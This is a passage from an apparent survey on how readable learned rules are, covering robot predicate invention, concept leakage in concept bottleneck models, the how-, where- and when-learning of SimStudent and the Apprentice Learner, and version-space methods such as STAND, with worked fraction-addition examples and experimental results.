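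With six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table, this method produced a correct plan in all 15 tests on new versions of the task. With ten demonstrations of using a juicer, it succeeded in 10 of 15. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations succeeded in 11 of the table tests and 5 of the juicer tests. The selected predicates included `IsEraser` and `JuiceMachineOpen`, which nobody had written in advance. But people still provided the skills, such as grasping and wiping, and gave them descriptive names. They also described every relevant object and wrote the predicates needed to state the goals, such as `WipedOffTable`.

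McDermott's test gives a different result here. `NoObjectsOnTop` has no code that defines an empty table. The program puts the name into a question for the vision-language model and uses the answer, so renaming the predicate G0034 would break it. The name helps determine what the predicate means, but the model can still apply it wrongly. Athalye and colleagues traced every failure in the real-world tests to a predicate the model had evaluated incorrectly. In those cases, a person could have read the robot's rules, found no errors, and still been surprised by the plan.

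Athalye and colleagues' method learns only from successful demonstrations. They describe two related systems, VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper, that let the robot try out its skills and look for predicates that separate successes from failures. Trying out skills takes more time on the robot, but a failed attempt could expose a misleading predicate that successful demonstrations would never test.

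### Concept leakage

A named concept can also carry information unrelated to its name. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks with two stages. The first stage scores a list of named concepts, such as "black wings", and the second uses the scores to predict something else, such as a bird's species. A reader should be able to explain the prediction in terms of the concepts. Concept leakage occurs when the scores contain other information and the second stage uses it.

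Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. One network learned to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and a second network had to tell from these two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Since the correct answer for both concepts was always no, the second network should have done no better than guessing, at 50%, but its accuracy was 69%.

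The scores carried extra information because they were probabilities. An image that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, even if the network is fairly sure that neither is a 4. The two scores therefore describe the image's general shape. Both correlated strongly with the main way in which the images differed, which is enough on its own to tell odd from even 86% of the time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, so the leakage here is 19 percentage points.

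Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when the first stage was trained separately. Earlier researchers had hoped separate training would prevent it, because the first stage then isn't trained to help with the second stage's task. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding spare, unnamed scores to absorb any missing information, and a method that makes the concept scores uncorrelated, but neither stopped the leakage.

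A simpler remedy is to turn each score into a yes or no before passing it on. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a model that does this and trains its two stages separately can't leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more about an image than one might expect. These views are compatible, since a single yes or no can't show how much a digit looks like a 4, but many of them together may still narrow down which digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore also recommend having experts revise the list of concepts, especially when the scores predict the answer much better than the yes-or-no versions do.

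In some cases, leakage could be dangerous. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode the spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information, and could get a worse recommendation.

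*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are rarely complete. In one test, models had to identify birds with only 22 named concepts. A model with little leakage was right 47.6% of the time, and one with 500 additional unnamed scores was right 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model to give the right answer when someone sets all the named concepts to their true values. As a result, correcting a concept improved its predictions, which often doesn't happen with such models. The second model was also about as accurate as the first on the named concepts.

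Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the field's usual measures. This argument is good for someone who wants to correct the model's mistakes, but weaker for someone who wants to know why the model chose a particular species, because about 26 points of its accuracy depend on unnamed scores. A reader can trace the less accurate model's answers, including the wrong ones, to 22 named scores.

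AddNum doesn't have this problem, because `Equals` compares two numbers and returns only true or false. The robot's predicates are also true or false, so they can't pass on degrees of probability. But a neural network still sets their values, and it might, for example, identify an eraser by its colour. A rule that uses `IsEraser` would then work in the room where people had tested it but fail in a room with an eraser of another colour.

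### Did people do the hard part by hand?

A sceptic could object that the designers did the hardest part of the learning themselves. The fraction learner didn't have to discover addition, or that the screen consists of boxes, or that comparing two numbers might be useful. Weitekamp and colleagues similarly complain that older cognitive systems relied too heavily on hand-coded knowledge of the task.

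They defend their approach by saying that students also arrive with prior knowledge. Children who start on fractions can usually add and multiply, and they can see which number is underneath. A model of how they learn fractions would be worse without these abilities. The defence works for `Add`, but not for a function that extracts coefficients. Li and colleagues wanted SimStudent to learn what a coefficient is because beginners in algebra can't be assumed to know.

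Even if each function is reasonable, the choice of functions might give the program an unfair advantage. A child knows many operations that have nothing to do with fractions, while the 2025 learner had just two operations in total. But the short list doesn't seem to be the main reason the program learns so fast. In 2021, Weitekamp and colleagues gave their program a longer list for both tasks, including subtraction and division, and didn't mark any source boxes. Its error still fell below 10% within 15 problems. MacLellan's programs also learned seven quite different subjects from the same six operators.

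A program can start with the right functions and still learn slowly. Weitekamp and colleagues note that when MacLellan and Gupta gave neural networks ready-made actions equivalent to those a rule learner would have built, the networks still needed thousands of practice problems. This fits Weitekamp and colleagues' view that the gap in speed between the two kinds of program comes mostly from how they learn.

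The objection applies more strongly to readability. `Equals` is clear to a reader because a person chose it for a meaning that people already share, and it would be just as clear if the program had needed 10,000 problems to learn when to use it. Its clarity also doesn't depend on whether children, too, know about equality before their first lesson on fractions.

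## Turning demonstrations into skills

Once the designers have chosen a vocabulary, the program builds rules from it. SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner do this with three mechanisms. How-learning finds a calculation that reproduces what the teacher did, where-learning finds the boxes that the calculation reads from and writes to, and when-learning finds the conditions under which the result is correct. AI2T adds process-learning, which arranges the skills into a larger procedure.

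At each step of a problem, the program looks for skills that apply to the screen. If it finds one, the program tries that skill, and the tutor marks the attempt right or wrong. Otherwise, it asks for a demonstration. It then checks whether a skill it already has could have produced the demonstrated value, and creates a new skill only if none could.

### How-learning

Suppose a column in long addition contains 7 and 5, and the teacher writes 2 below it. The program can add two or three numbers and take the ones digit or tens digit of a number. It has to find a combination of these operations that turns the numbers on the screen into 2.

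SimStudent uses iterative deepening. It tries each operation alone, then every combination in which one operation feeds into another, and so on until it finds the value or reaches a limit. The number of combinations grows very quickly with depth. In 2021, Weitekamp and colleagues gave the example of a program with seven functions and four numbers on the screen. A formula two levels deep, such as (a + b) ÷ (c − d), has three operations and four inputs, so there are about 7³ × 4⁴ = 87,808 possibilities.

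The learner in the 2025 experiment uses a faster method, which Weitekamp and colleagues call Set Chaining. It works forwards in waves, with each distinct value from one wave becoming an input to the next. From 7 and 5, the first wave produces 10, 12 and 14 by adding two numbers, and 15, 17, 19 and 21 by adding three. The second wave takes the ones digit of 12 and gets 2. The program records that 12 came from 7 + 5, so it can trace the result back and write `OnesDigit(Add(7, 5))`. Even if many calculations in the first wave give 12, the second wave uses it only once, which saves a lot of work.

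The same search finds that 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, which has a tens digit of 2. When several formulas fit, the program chooses the one with the fewest operations and arguments, which is correct here. It then replaces the numbers with variables to get `OnesDigit(Add(Arg0, Arg1))`, the How part of the new skill.

The simplest formula isn't always the right one. In the 2021 example, 130 formulas produced the demonstrated value of 2, including one that copied a 2 from elsewhere on the screen and one that subtracted 5 from 7. If the teacher marks the boxes used in the calculation, 20 formulas remain. If the teacher also labels a demonstration in the next problem as the same skill, only one formula fits both.

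AI2T sometimes finds thousands of explanations for a single step. Weitekamp and colleagues let the teacher narrow them down by clicking on the boxes the step used, typing the formula in words or symbols, or choosing from a list. Lee and colleagues instead improve the order of the search, and reached the intended calculations with 93.8% fewer attempts than in random order.

### Where-learning

The How part requires a set of boxes to use, and where-learning finds sets that might fit. Each set consists of the arguments, which the skill reads, and the selection (`Sel`), where it writes.

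Where-learning starts with a narrow pattern and widens it. After one demonstration in the right-hand column of an addition problem, the pattern includes the three boxes' identifiers, their positions relative to each other and some facts about their neighbours, so it fits only those boxes. If the teacher then demonstrates the same skill in the middle column, the program drops every condition that isn't true of both demonstrations, including the identifiers and most other details. The remaining conditions are that the boxes are in a vertical line and only the bottom one is editable, so the skill now applies to any column.

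The result is the most specific pattern the program can express that covers every demonstration so far. Some skills need to keep facts about neighbouring boxes. For example, the skill that carries a 1 must write it in the next column to the left, and the program can express this only through the links between neighbouring boxes.

SimStudent widens its patterns in a different way, because it locates boxes by their place in a table. After demonstrations in row 2, columns 3 and 4, it may generalise to any column in row 2, and later to any row as well. The Apprentice Learner also has a simpler option that stores the sets of boxes the teacher used, without generalising. This works only as long as the layout stays the same.

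There is a good reason to start narrow. If a skill has k arguments and the screen has n boxes, a pattern with no conditions would fit

n! / (n − k − 1)!

different sets of boxes. With 20 boxes and two arguments, that is 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840. The program would try a huge number of pointless actions, and when-learning would have to rule them all out. In most versions, where-learning therefore learns only from correct actions, mainly demonstrations, and ignores negative feedback.

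### When-learning

When-learning determines whether a skill should act on a particular set of boxes. Unlike the other mechanisms, it needs examples of mistakes as well as successes. It usually starts with few or no conditions, so the skill acts too often at first, but each mistake gives the program information that a demonstration wouldn't. Weitekamp and colleagues cite Matsuda's finding that SimStudent learned considerably more when it made mistakes and got feedback than when it saw only correct examples.

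The Apprentice Learner often uses a decision tree for this. The tree looks for the test that best separates the successes from the mistakes, splits the examples accordingly, and repeats the process within each group. One common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the share of the group's examples in class c. It is 0 for a group that contains only successes or only mistakes, and 0.5 for an even mixture. The tree chooses the test that lowers the average impurity most. Each path from the root to a group of successes then gives a set of conditions joined by "and", and different paths are alternatives joined by "or".

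SimStudent uses a program called FOIL (First-Order Inductive Learner), which learns rules of the same general form in a different way. FOIL adds tests to a rule until the rule excludes all the mistakes. It then sets aside the successes that the rule covers and builds another rule for the remaining successes. While it searches, FOIL can also introduce new variables, such as A for "the box below Arg0", and then look for a test on A. This is flexible, but the search can take a lot of computing.

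In 2025, Weitekamp and colleagues replaced that search with relative featurization, which renames every fact about the screen before passing it to the decision tree. The program links neighbouring boxes on the screen, finds the shortest path from the skill's own boxes to every other box, and uses that path in the new name. If Arg0 is the left numerator, the fact that the left denominator is 5 becomes `Arg0.below.value = 5`.

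Relative names let when-learning combine what it learns in different places. In long addition, a skill that fills in a column should apply only after the student has filled in the column to its right. The program can learn this as one condition about `Sel.right` that works for every column, whereas with ordinary box names it would have to learn it separately for each one.

A tree can also change unexpectedly, because the program refits it to all its examples after each correction, and the new tree may use different tests. Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *STAND*, measured how often refitting brought back the kind of mistake a user would already have corrected, such as applying a skill where it doesn't belong. On artificial data with 400 features, the rate for ordinary decision trees was 7.3% per refit. Someone who has approved a rule may therefore need to read it again after the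 next correction.

*Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (MacLellan, Stowers and Brady, 2024) describes a version of the Apprentice Learner that makes this choice without relying on explicit conditions. Each skill also has a function that predicts its future reward. A correct step earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and internal steps carry a small penalty. The program uses the matching skill with the highest prediction, or requests a hint if no reward is predicted for any of them. A reader can still see what each skill calculates, but has to compare predictions instead of reading a condition to learn when the program will use it.

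### Process-learning

With only the three mechanisms above, each skill's conditions have to determine the order of the steps. This can make the conditions complicated. In long addition, for example, the skill for each new column needs a condition that checks whether the previous column requires a carry.

When Weitekamp and colleagues first tested AI2T with users, it didn't yet have process-learning, so they gave it an easier version of the task. In that version, the student wrote a 0 whenever there was nothing to carry, so the program only had to check whether the carry box was full.

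The final version of AI2T stores the order separately in a hierarchical task network. For fractions, the top-level task is to combine two fractions, and the network has one method for each of the tutor's three kinds of problems.

Converting the fractions is a subtask with its own method, and the lowest level of the network consists of single skills. Each method can have preconditions, which when-learning finds in the usual way. A test for equal denominators can therefore apply to a whole method instead of being repeated in every skill the method uses. As a result, a person who reads only the skill that adds two numerators might not find the test.

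AI2T builds the network from the demonstrated sequences of actions. After one solution, it treats every step as required, in the order shown. If the teacher later fills in the boxes in a different order, or demonstrates several actions at the same point in a problem, AI2T marks those steps as an unordered group. It can also learn that a step is optional or happens only under certain conditions, as carrying a 1 does.

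Process-learning starts with strict assumptions, like where-learning, and relaxes them as it sees more examples. Earlier versions of the Apprentice Learner had to make mistakes to learn the order of steps, and often worked on columns out of order until the teacher had corrected them several times. After 20 problems of simulated training on addition, AI2T allowed exactly the right actions at almost 100% of steps with process-learning, compared with 85% without it.

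### A policy with several parts

How-, where- and when-learning each produce one part of the policy shown in the first section:

When(s, Where(s)) → How(Where(s)) = a.

Let s be the screen for 2/5 + 1/5. For the skill AddNum, Where(s) returns the two numerators as arguments and the answer's numerator as the selection. Next, When checks whether the skill should act on these boxes. If it should, How adds 2 and 1, and the action a is to write 3 in the selected box. If several skills pass their checks, the Apprentice Learner can rank them by each skill's record of successes. Weitekamp and colleagues call this fourth component which-learning but consider it much less important than the others.

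The general form, π(s) → a, doesn't require the program to represent the choice of boxes separately from the calculation or the conditions. In reinforcement learning, the designers usually provide the list of possible actions, whereas the rule learner uses How and Where to create the actions and When to choose among them.

The separation also lets the rule learner limit what it changes after a mistake. It can identify which skill produced the action and which boxes that skill used, so it can use the correction to update only that skill's When part. A neural network adjusts many weights at once, which may also change its behaviour on other problems.

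### One skill, two corrections

An example worked out by hand, rather than taken from an experiment, shows how AddNum could develop. The program starts with `Add`, `Multiply` and the feature `Equals`, but no skills. Its first problem is 2/5 + 1/5, and the teacher writes 3 in the numerator of the answer.

The only single operation that produces 3 from the numbers on the screen is 2 + 1. How-learning therefore creates a skill that adds two numbers, and where-learning records the boxes involved. The new skill has no conditions yet:

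- **How:** `Add(Arg0, Arg1)`
- **Where:** Arg0 is the left numerator, Arg1 is the right numerator, and `Sel` is the answer's numerator.
- **When:** always

The next problem is 2/5 + 1/3. The skill adds the numerators again and writes 3, which the tutor marks as wrong because the student should convert the fractions first. When-learning now has one success and one mistake to compare. The denominators were equal only in the success. Other tests fit too, such as "the right denominator isn't 3", but suppose the tree chooses `Equals`.

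The teacher then shows the program how to convert the fractions to 6/15 + 5/15, and writes 11 in the answer's numerator. The program can explain this with the skill it already has, since 6 + 5 = 11. The 5 could also have come from the original problem, but the program chooses the explanation that changes the skill least, and the converted numerators sit side by side like the original ones. It therefore stores the converted numerators as a second set of boxes for AddNum.

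The condition doesn't need to change. Arg0 and Arg1 now stand for the converted numerators, so `Arg0.below` and `Arg1.below` are the converted denominators, which are both 15. A condition that referred to the original denominators would fail, because those are still 5 and 3.

The third problem is 2/5 × 1/5. The denominators are equal, so AddNum acts again and writes 3, but the correct numerator is 2. The program now has two successes and two mistakes, with a Gini impurity of 0.5. Splitting them by whether the denominators are equal puts one mistake in a group of its own and leaves two successes and one mistake together. The average impurity falls to

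¾ × [1 − (⅔)² − (⅓)²] + ¼ × 0 = ⅓.

Splitting them by the sign gives the same result. The tree can start with either test and then needs the other to remove the remaining mistake. The table shows the skill's conditions after each problem.

| Problem | What happens | When part afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 + 1/5 | The teacher writes 3. | Always |
| 2/5 + 1/3 | The program writes 3, and the tutor rejects it. | `Equals(Arg0.below.value, Arg1.below.value)` |
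| 2/5 × 1/5 | The program writes 3, and the tutor rejects it. | The sign is a plus, and `Equals(Arg0.below.value, Arg1.below.value)` |

### Tracing an error to its source

Both mistakes in this example came from the When part. The skill read the right boxes and added the numbers correctly, but it shouldn't have acted. If the program had written 2 as the numerator of 2/5 + 1/5, it might have multiplied the numerators instead of adding them, which would be an error in the How part. If it had written 3 in the denominator's box, the error would probably be in the Where part.

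Unlike a neural network, the program records the skill and the boxes that led to each action, so a person can check these possibilities in order.

The program itself assigns blame less carefully. It generally sends negative feedback to when-learning, even if the fault lies elsewhere. In 2021, Weitekamp and colleagues gave the example of a teacher who simplifies 2x + 2x to 4x. The program might learn to multiply the coefficients, since 2 × 2 is also 4, and would then write 15x for 5x + 3x.

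The error is in the How part, but the program applies the correction to the When part. It could learn to multiply the coefficients only when they are equal, which fits both examples but is still wrong. It would probably then ask for a demonstration of 5x + 3x and learn a second skill that adds the coefficients. The faulty skill might remain alongside the correct one, unnoticed until a problem such as 3x + 3x meets its condition. Weitekamp and colleagues note that which-learning can help by ranking such skills lower or removing them.

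The program can also attribute a demonstrated step to the wrong skill because that skill happens to give the same value, which adds a false success to the skill's examples. Some versions assume that only one action is correct at each step, so they count a success for one skill as a mistake for all the others. A single wrong explanation can then affect the conditions of many skills, and a reader may have to look at the history of one skill to explain a strange condition in another.

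### Does dividing up the work speed up learning?

In 2025, Weitekamp and colleagues tested these mechanisms with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They trained several learners on fractions and three-digit addition and counted how many problems each one needed before its average error fell below 10%.

The learners with a single mechanism chose from a fixed list of actions. One was a deep Q-network, the neural network described in the first section, and another was a decision tree. After every mistake, both also trained on the correct action. The learner with two mechanisms built its skills with how-learning, but used one decision tree to decide both where and when to use them. The learner with three mechanisms made these two decisions separately.

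| Learner | Fractions | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network with demonstrations | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| Decision tree with demonstrations | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Two mechanisms | 17 | 270 |
| Three mechanisms, without relative featurization | 33 | 38 |
| Three mechanisms | 20 | 19 |

Without demonstrations, the deep Q-network never reached the threshold. Proximal policy optimization, another popular method for training neural networks, needed 30,642 addition problems to reach it and never reached it in fractions. It was trained without demonstrations because it can learn only from actions its current policy produces.

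The biggest improvement came from how-learning. The decision tree needed about 114 times as many problems as the learner with two mechanisms in fractions, and 29 times as many in addition. The difference between the network and the decision tree was much smaller, especially in addition, so using symbolic rules instead of weights explains only a small part of the gap.

Learning where a skill applies separately from when to use it did not help with fractions, where two learning mechanisms did slightly better than three. Most skills in the fraction tutor apply to one box and appear once per problem, so there is little to gain from recognising the same situation in different places. In column addition, the same skills apply to every column, and the separation reduced the number of problems needed from 270 to 19.

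The addition experiment used the simple version of where-learning, which only remembers sets of boxes, so the improvement didn't come from a general pattern for columns. Even without relative featurization, the learner needed just 38 problems, so most of the improvement seems to come from judging each possible use of a skill separately. Relative featurization then halved the number of problems needed.

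The number of mechanisms doesn't fully explain the results either. In the 2021 version of the experiment, Weitekamp and colleagues also tried two decision trees, one to choose the box and one to choose what to put in it. On addition problems, the two trees learned no faster than one, and on fractions they needed about 30,000 problems instead of 2,000. The two trees learned independently, whereas how-learning identifies the relevant boxes for where-learning, and where-learning determines which cases when-learning compares.

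### Limits of the comparison

The neural networks started from scratch, so we can learn little from the experiment about models that have already learned a lot of mathematics. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) tested two such models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, on 30 topics. They gave the models about three to ten problems per topic and included earlier steps and the tutor's feedback on them in the prompt. The models' error rates fell much as those of human students did.

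Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that this counts as learning new skills. The examples in the prompt didn't change the models' weights, and before the test the models had already trained on more mathematics problems than a person solves in a lifetime. They suspect that the examples mostly showed the models where to write their answers and in what order. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Either way, a neural network doesn't always need thousands of problems to adapt to a new tutor.

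The networks in the ablation also had to pick each number from a list, while the rule learners could calculate it. This probably accounts for only part of the gap in speed (see the previous section).

In long addition, the rule learners also knew which boxes the teacher had used. Without this information, the 2021 experiment still found a large gap between two mechanisms (170 problems) and three (15 problems). But the learner behind the figure of 19 had more help from its teacher than the network did.

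A tutoring system with an average error just below 10% would also be of little use. The learner with three mechanisms took about 130 problems to bring its error below 1%. Both experiments used only two school tasks, whose clear rules and noise-free data suit this kind of learner particularly well.

The experiment measured how fast the programs learned, and nobody had to read or explain what they had learned. Speed and readability may even conflict. Relative featurization sped up learning, but it produces conditions such as `Equals(Arg0.below.value, Arg1.below.value)`. The slower version would refer directly to the left and right denominators, which many people would probably find easier to read.

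## When several skills fit the same demonstrations

The learner that turned 5x + 3x into 15x had seen only one demonstration, in which 2x + 2x became 4x. Multiplying the coefficients fits that demonstration as well as adding them does, so the error doesn't point to a bad search. The preference for simple formulas that Weitekamp and colleagues built into their learner doesn't help, because both formulas have one operation and two arguments. The choice may then depend on something as trivial as the order in which a programmer listed the primitive functions.

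Suppose someone opens the program and reads `Multiply(Arg0, Arg1)`. The rule correctly shows what the program will do next, but it doesn't show that the lesson taught multiplication, because the lesson supported addition equally well. If the program had happened to store `Add(Arg0, Arg1)`, the reader would probably have concluded that the same lesson had taught it to combine like terms. Learned rewards have a similar problem, as the example of the courier and the bridge showed.

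A wrong guess about the calculation can also affect the rest of the skill. In the long-addition example where 130 formulas produced the demonstrated 2, Weitekamp and colleagues counted 27 ordered sets of numbers that those formulas could use. Each set gives where-learning a different pattern to start from. If the teacher marks the boxes used in the calculation, only two sets remain.

According to Weitekamp and colleagues, marking the boxes in AI2T very often leaves just one explanation. But it can't settle 2x + 2x, because both formulas, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, use the same two coefficients. The teacher would have to state the formula or give another example.

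### Searching near the part that changed

A person who sees c² = 5² + 12² become c² = 25 + 144 will probably assume that the 25 came from 5². A program that treats all numbers as equally relevant might instead get 25 by multiplying 5 by itself, squaring −5, or raising 5 to the exponent in c².

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues described a way of using the layout of an expression to decide which explanations to try first:

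1. Turn the expressions before and after the step into trees. In the tree for 5² + 12², the addition is at the top, the two powers are below it, and each power has its base and exponent below that.
2. Align the two trees. The additions match, so their first arguments, 5² and 25, probably match too. Copy any part that hasn't changed, such as c².
3. For each changed number, use the matching part of the first expression as an anchor. If the anchor is a calculation the program can carry out, such as 5², try that first.
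4. If this fails, bring in other numbers and operations from the expression, starting with those closest to the anchor. Try numbers and operations that don't appear in the expression only after that.
5. Combine the explanations of the changed numbers into a procedure for the whole step.

The distance between two nodes u and v of the tree is the number of links on the path between them:

d(u, v) = [depth(u) − depth(a)] + [depth(v) − depth(a)],

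where a is their lowest common ancestor. From the power 5², its own base is one link away. The base 12 is three links away, because the path goes up to the addition and then down twice.

The alignment in the second step comes from the program described in *SMTB*. *SMTB* compares this program with the Structure-Mapping Engine, an older program for finding analogies, on the step from 4x + 1 = 3² to 4x + 1 = 9. The older program matches two expressions only if everything inside them also matches. The 3 and the 2 have no counterparts in the second equation, so it can't match the two equations as wholes. It finds that 4x + 1 appears in both, but not that 3² and 9 occupy the same place. The newer program matches smaller pieces separately, so it can use the shared position of 3² and 9 on the right-hand side.

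Lee and colleagues tested the method on 70 worked steps from algebra, geometry, calculus, vectors and matrices, which contained 120 changed numbers. For each changed number, the researchers wrote down in advance the intended calculation and which numbers on the page it should use. The program could use five arithmetic operations and the whole numbers from −10 to 10. Every version of the search covered the same possible calculations and eventually found the intended one, so the versions differed only in the order in which they tried them.

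| Order of search | Intended explanation found first, out of 120 | Calculations tried |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 | 39,194 |
| Anything visible in the expression first | 62 | 6,713.5 |
| Anchor first, then random | 98 | 3,897 |
| Anchor first, then the nearest numbers | 104 | 853.5 |
| Anchor first, then the nearest numbers and operations (the full method) | 104 | 2,442 |

All figures except those for the full method are medians over 100 runs, because the other versions involve some randomness. "Found first" means that no other calculation had produced the right number earlier in the search.

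The full method tried 93.8% fewer calculations than the random search, which is a weak baseline. It tried 63.6% fewer than a stronger baseline, which simply tries what is on the page first. Ordering only the numbers by distance worked just as well as the full method and took about a third as many calculations.

The likely reason is that 23 of the 120 changes needed an operation that the original expression didn't show. For example, turning the derivative of 4x⁶ into 24x⁵ requires subtracting 1 from the exponent, but the original expression contains no subtraction. The full method tries the visible operations first, which wastes time in such cases. It did better on 27 further changes in expressions that showed at least four types of operation. For all 27, the first explanation it found was the intended one, and it tried 149 calculations, compared with 263.5 when only the numbers were ordered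 by distance.

Giving the program more prior knowledge increased the ambiguity. When Lee and colleagues gave it eight operations instead of five, the number of possible calculations rose by 61.7%. The full method still found 104 intended explanations first, but the version that uses less computation dropped to 101.

For someone who wants to read the learned procedure, the 16 cases in which the full method found another explanation first matter more than the time it saved. Mistakes also add up when a step changes several numbers. The program's first choice for the whole step was the intended procedure in 56 of the 70 steps, so a reader who saw only that choice would see an unintended procedure in one step out of five. Among the 41 steps with more than one change, the first choice was the intended procedure in 30.

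Some of these procedures would do no harm. Multiplying a number by itself gives the same answer as squaring it, so the difference would show only with another exponent. For 2³, the program would write 4 instead of 8. Lee and colleagues also count x − 1 and x + (−1) as different procedures, although they always give the same result. On new problems, the program's first choices gave 28 correct answers out of 32.

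The researchers had 16 groups of problems, each with one demonstration and two new problems. In each group, they used the first new problem as a second example to choose among the procedures the program had already found to explain the demonstration. The chosen procedure solved the second new problem in all 16 groups, and it had always ranked in the top three on the program's original list.

The learner also needs a second example to tell whether the 4 in 2x + 2x = 4x comes from 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. In the tree, the multiplication inside 2x is closer to the coefficient than the addition that joins the two terms, so distance gives the program no reason to prefer 2 + 2. Seeing 5x + 3x become 8x would rule out multiplication.

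The experiment was easier than ordinary how-learning in two ways. Every intended explanation used a single operation, and the program considered only single-operation explanations, although even the first step of a long addition can need two operations. In the tests on new problems, the researchers also told the program which numbers played which role, something where-learning would normally determine.

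### Keeping track of every condition that fits

Preconditions can be ambiguous too, but a program can deal with them more systematically. As Weitekamp and colleagues explained in 2021, changing one operation in a wrong formula doesn't reliably bring it closer to the right one, so a program may have to try a huge number of formulas. Conditions, however, have a natural order, because adding a test with "and" makes a condition apply to fewer cases and removing one makes it apply to more.

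Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, used this order to find all the rules in a given language that fit a set of examples. These rules make up the version space. With each new example, the method eliminates the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell applied it to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

The program can store only the most general rules that fit, called G, and the most specific ones, called S, instead of listing every rule. This is enough because, as the textbook chapter *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* states, a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it lies between some member of G and some member of S.

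Suppose the skill AddNum has correctly added the numerators in 2/5 + 1/5 and wrongly added them in 2/5 + 1/3, and that its conditions can use only three tests, joined by "and": the denominators are equal, the right denominator is 5, and the sign is a plus. Six conditions fit both examples. The table shows which of them still fit if the skill then gets 1/7 + 3/7 right and 2/5 × 1/5 wrong.

| Condition | After the first two problems | After 1/7 + 3/7 | After 2/5 × 1/5 |
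|---|---|---|---|
| The denominators are equal | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| The right denominator is 5 | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Equal denominators and a plus | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Right denominator 5 and a plus | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Equal denominators and right denominator 5 | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| All three tests | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |

After the first two problems, G contains "the denominators are equal" and "the right denominator is 5", while S contains the condition with all three tests. The correct condition lies between them. After all four problems, G and S both contain only the correct condition.

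A decision tree would display just one condition at every stage. After two problems, equal denominators and a right denominator of 5 each separate the success from the mistake perfectly, so a tie-break decides which one the tree displays. A reader who sees `Equals(Arg0.below.value, Arg1.below.value)` may conclude from that tie-break that the program has learned when to add fractions, or, on seeing "the right denominator is 5", that it has not.

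However, a single labeling mistake can leave a classic version space with no conditions at all. If the teacher accidentally marks 1/7 + 3/7 as wrong, the program eliminates the two conditions that should have survived and keeps the four that mention 5. The next correct addition of sevenths eliminates the remaining four. The standard method also becomes impractical when conditions can contain "or", which many skills need.

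### How STAND works

In the February 2026 version of *STAND*, Weitekamp and colleagues combine the idea of a version space with decision trees. An ordinary tree picks one of the best tests at each point, whereas STAND keeps all the tests that are nearly as good:

1. Put all of a skill's examples into one group and measure how well each test would separate the successes from the mistakes.
2. Let M be the improvement from the best test. Keep every test whose improvement is at least M(1 − α). With very few examples, α is close to 0.1, so STAND keeps tests within about 10% of the best. It reduces α as the group gets bigger, down to zero at 50 examples.
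3. Split the group using each of these tests in turn. If two tests produce a group with the same examples, store that group only once.
4. Repeat this for every mixed group until the remaining groups contain only successes or only mistakes. The different routes to these final groups make up the general set, G.
5. For each final group, record all the features that its examples share. These records make up the specific set, S.

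Trees that keep several tests at each point can become enormous, but many of their branches lead to the same examples. The third step lets those branches share a single group of examples, so STAND can often learn the whole collection of trees in only slightly more time than it takes to learn one.

In the AddNum example, both tests split the first two problems in the same way, so STAND needs only two final groups. There are two routes to the success, which one could write as

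(the denominators are equal | the right denominator is 5),

where the vertical bar separates alternatives. This is more honest than showing either condition alone, because the reader can see that the examples haven't settled the matter.

STAND also calculates how certain it is about a new case. Let x be a possible use of the skill, and let c be the label "right" or "wrong". The certainty is

Cert(c | x) = Cert_S(c | x) · Agr_G(x).

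The first factor measures how closely x resembles earlier examples with that label:

Cert_S(c | x) = Σ_{k: label c} wₖmₖ(x) / Σₖ wₖ.

The denominator sums over every final group that x can reach, and the numerator sums over only those with label c. For each group k, mₖ(x) is the weighted share of the group's recorded features that x also has, and wₖ is the group's weight. STAND gives less weight to groups with few examples and to groups it reached through tests slightly worse than the best.

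The second factor, Agr_G(x), measures how much the alternative routes agree. Among the tests that lead into the groups x passes through, STAND divides the total weight of those x satisfies by the total weight of all of them.

For instance, take 2/9 + 5/9 after the first two problems, with all weights equal. One route leads to the success because the denominators are equal, and another leads to the mistake because the right denominator isn't 5. The new problem shares two of three recorded features with each group, so Cert_S is ⅔ ÷ 2 = ⅓ for each label. The problem satisfies two of the four tests leading into these groups, so Agr_G is ½. The certainty that AddNum should act is therefore ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, or about 17%, and the certainty that it shouldn't is the same.

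The next table gives the results of this calculation for three new problems, before and after the program learns that 1/7 + 3/7 was correct.

| New problem | Should AddNum act? | Certainty that it should, after two examples | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/5 + 1/5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2/9 + 5/9 | Yes | 17% | 100% |
| 2/5 × 1/5 | No | 67% | 50% |

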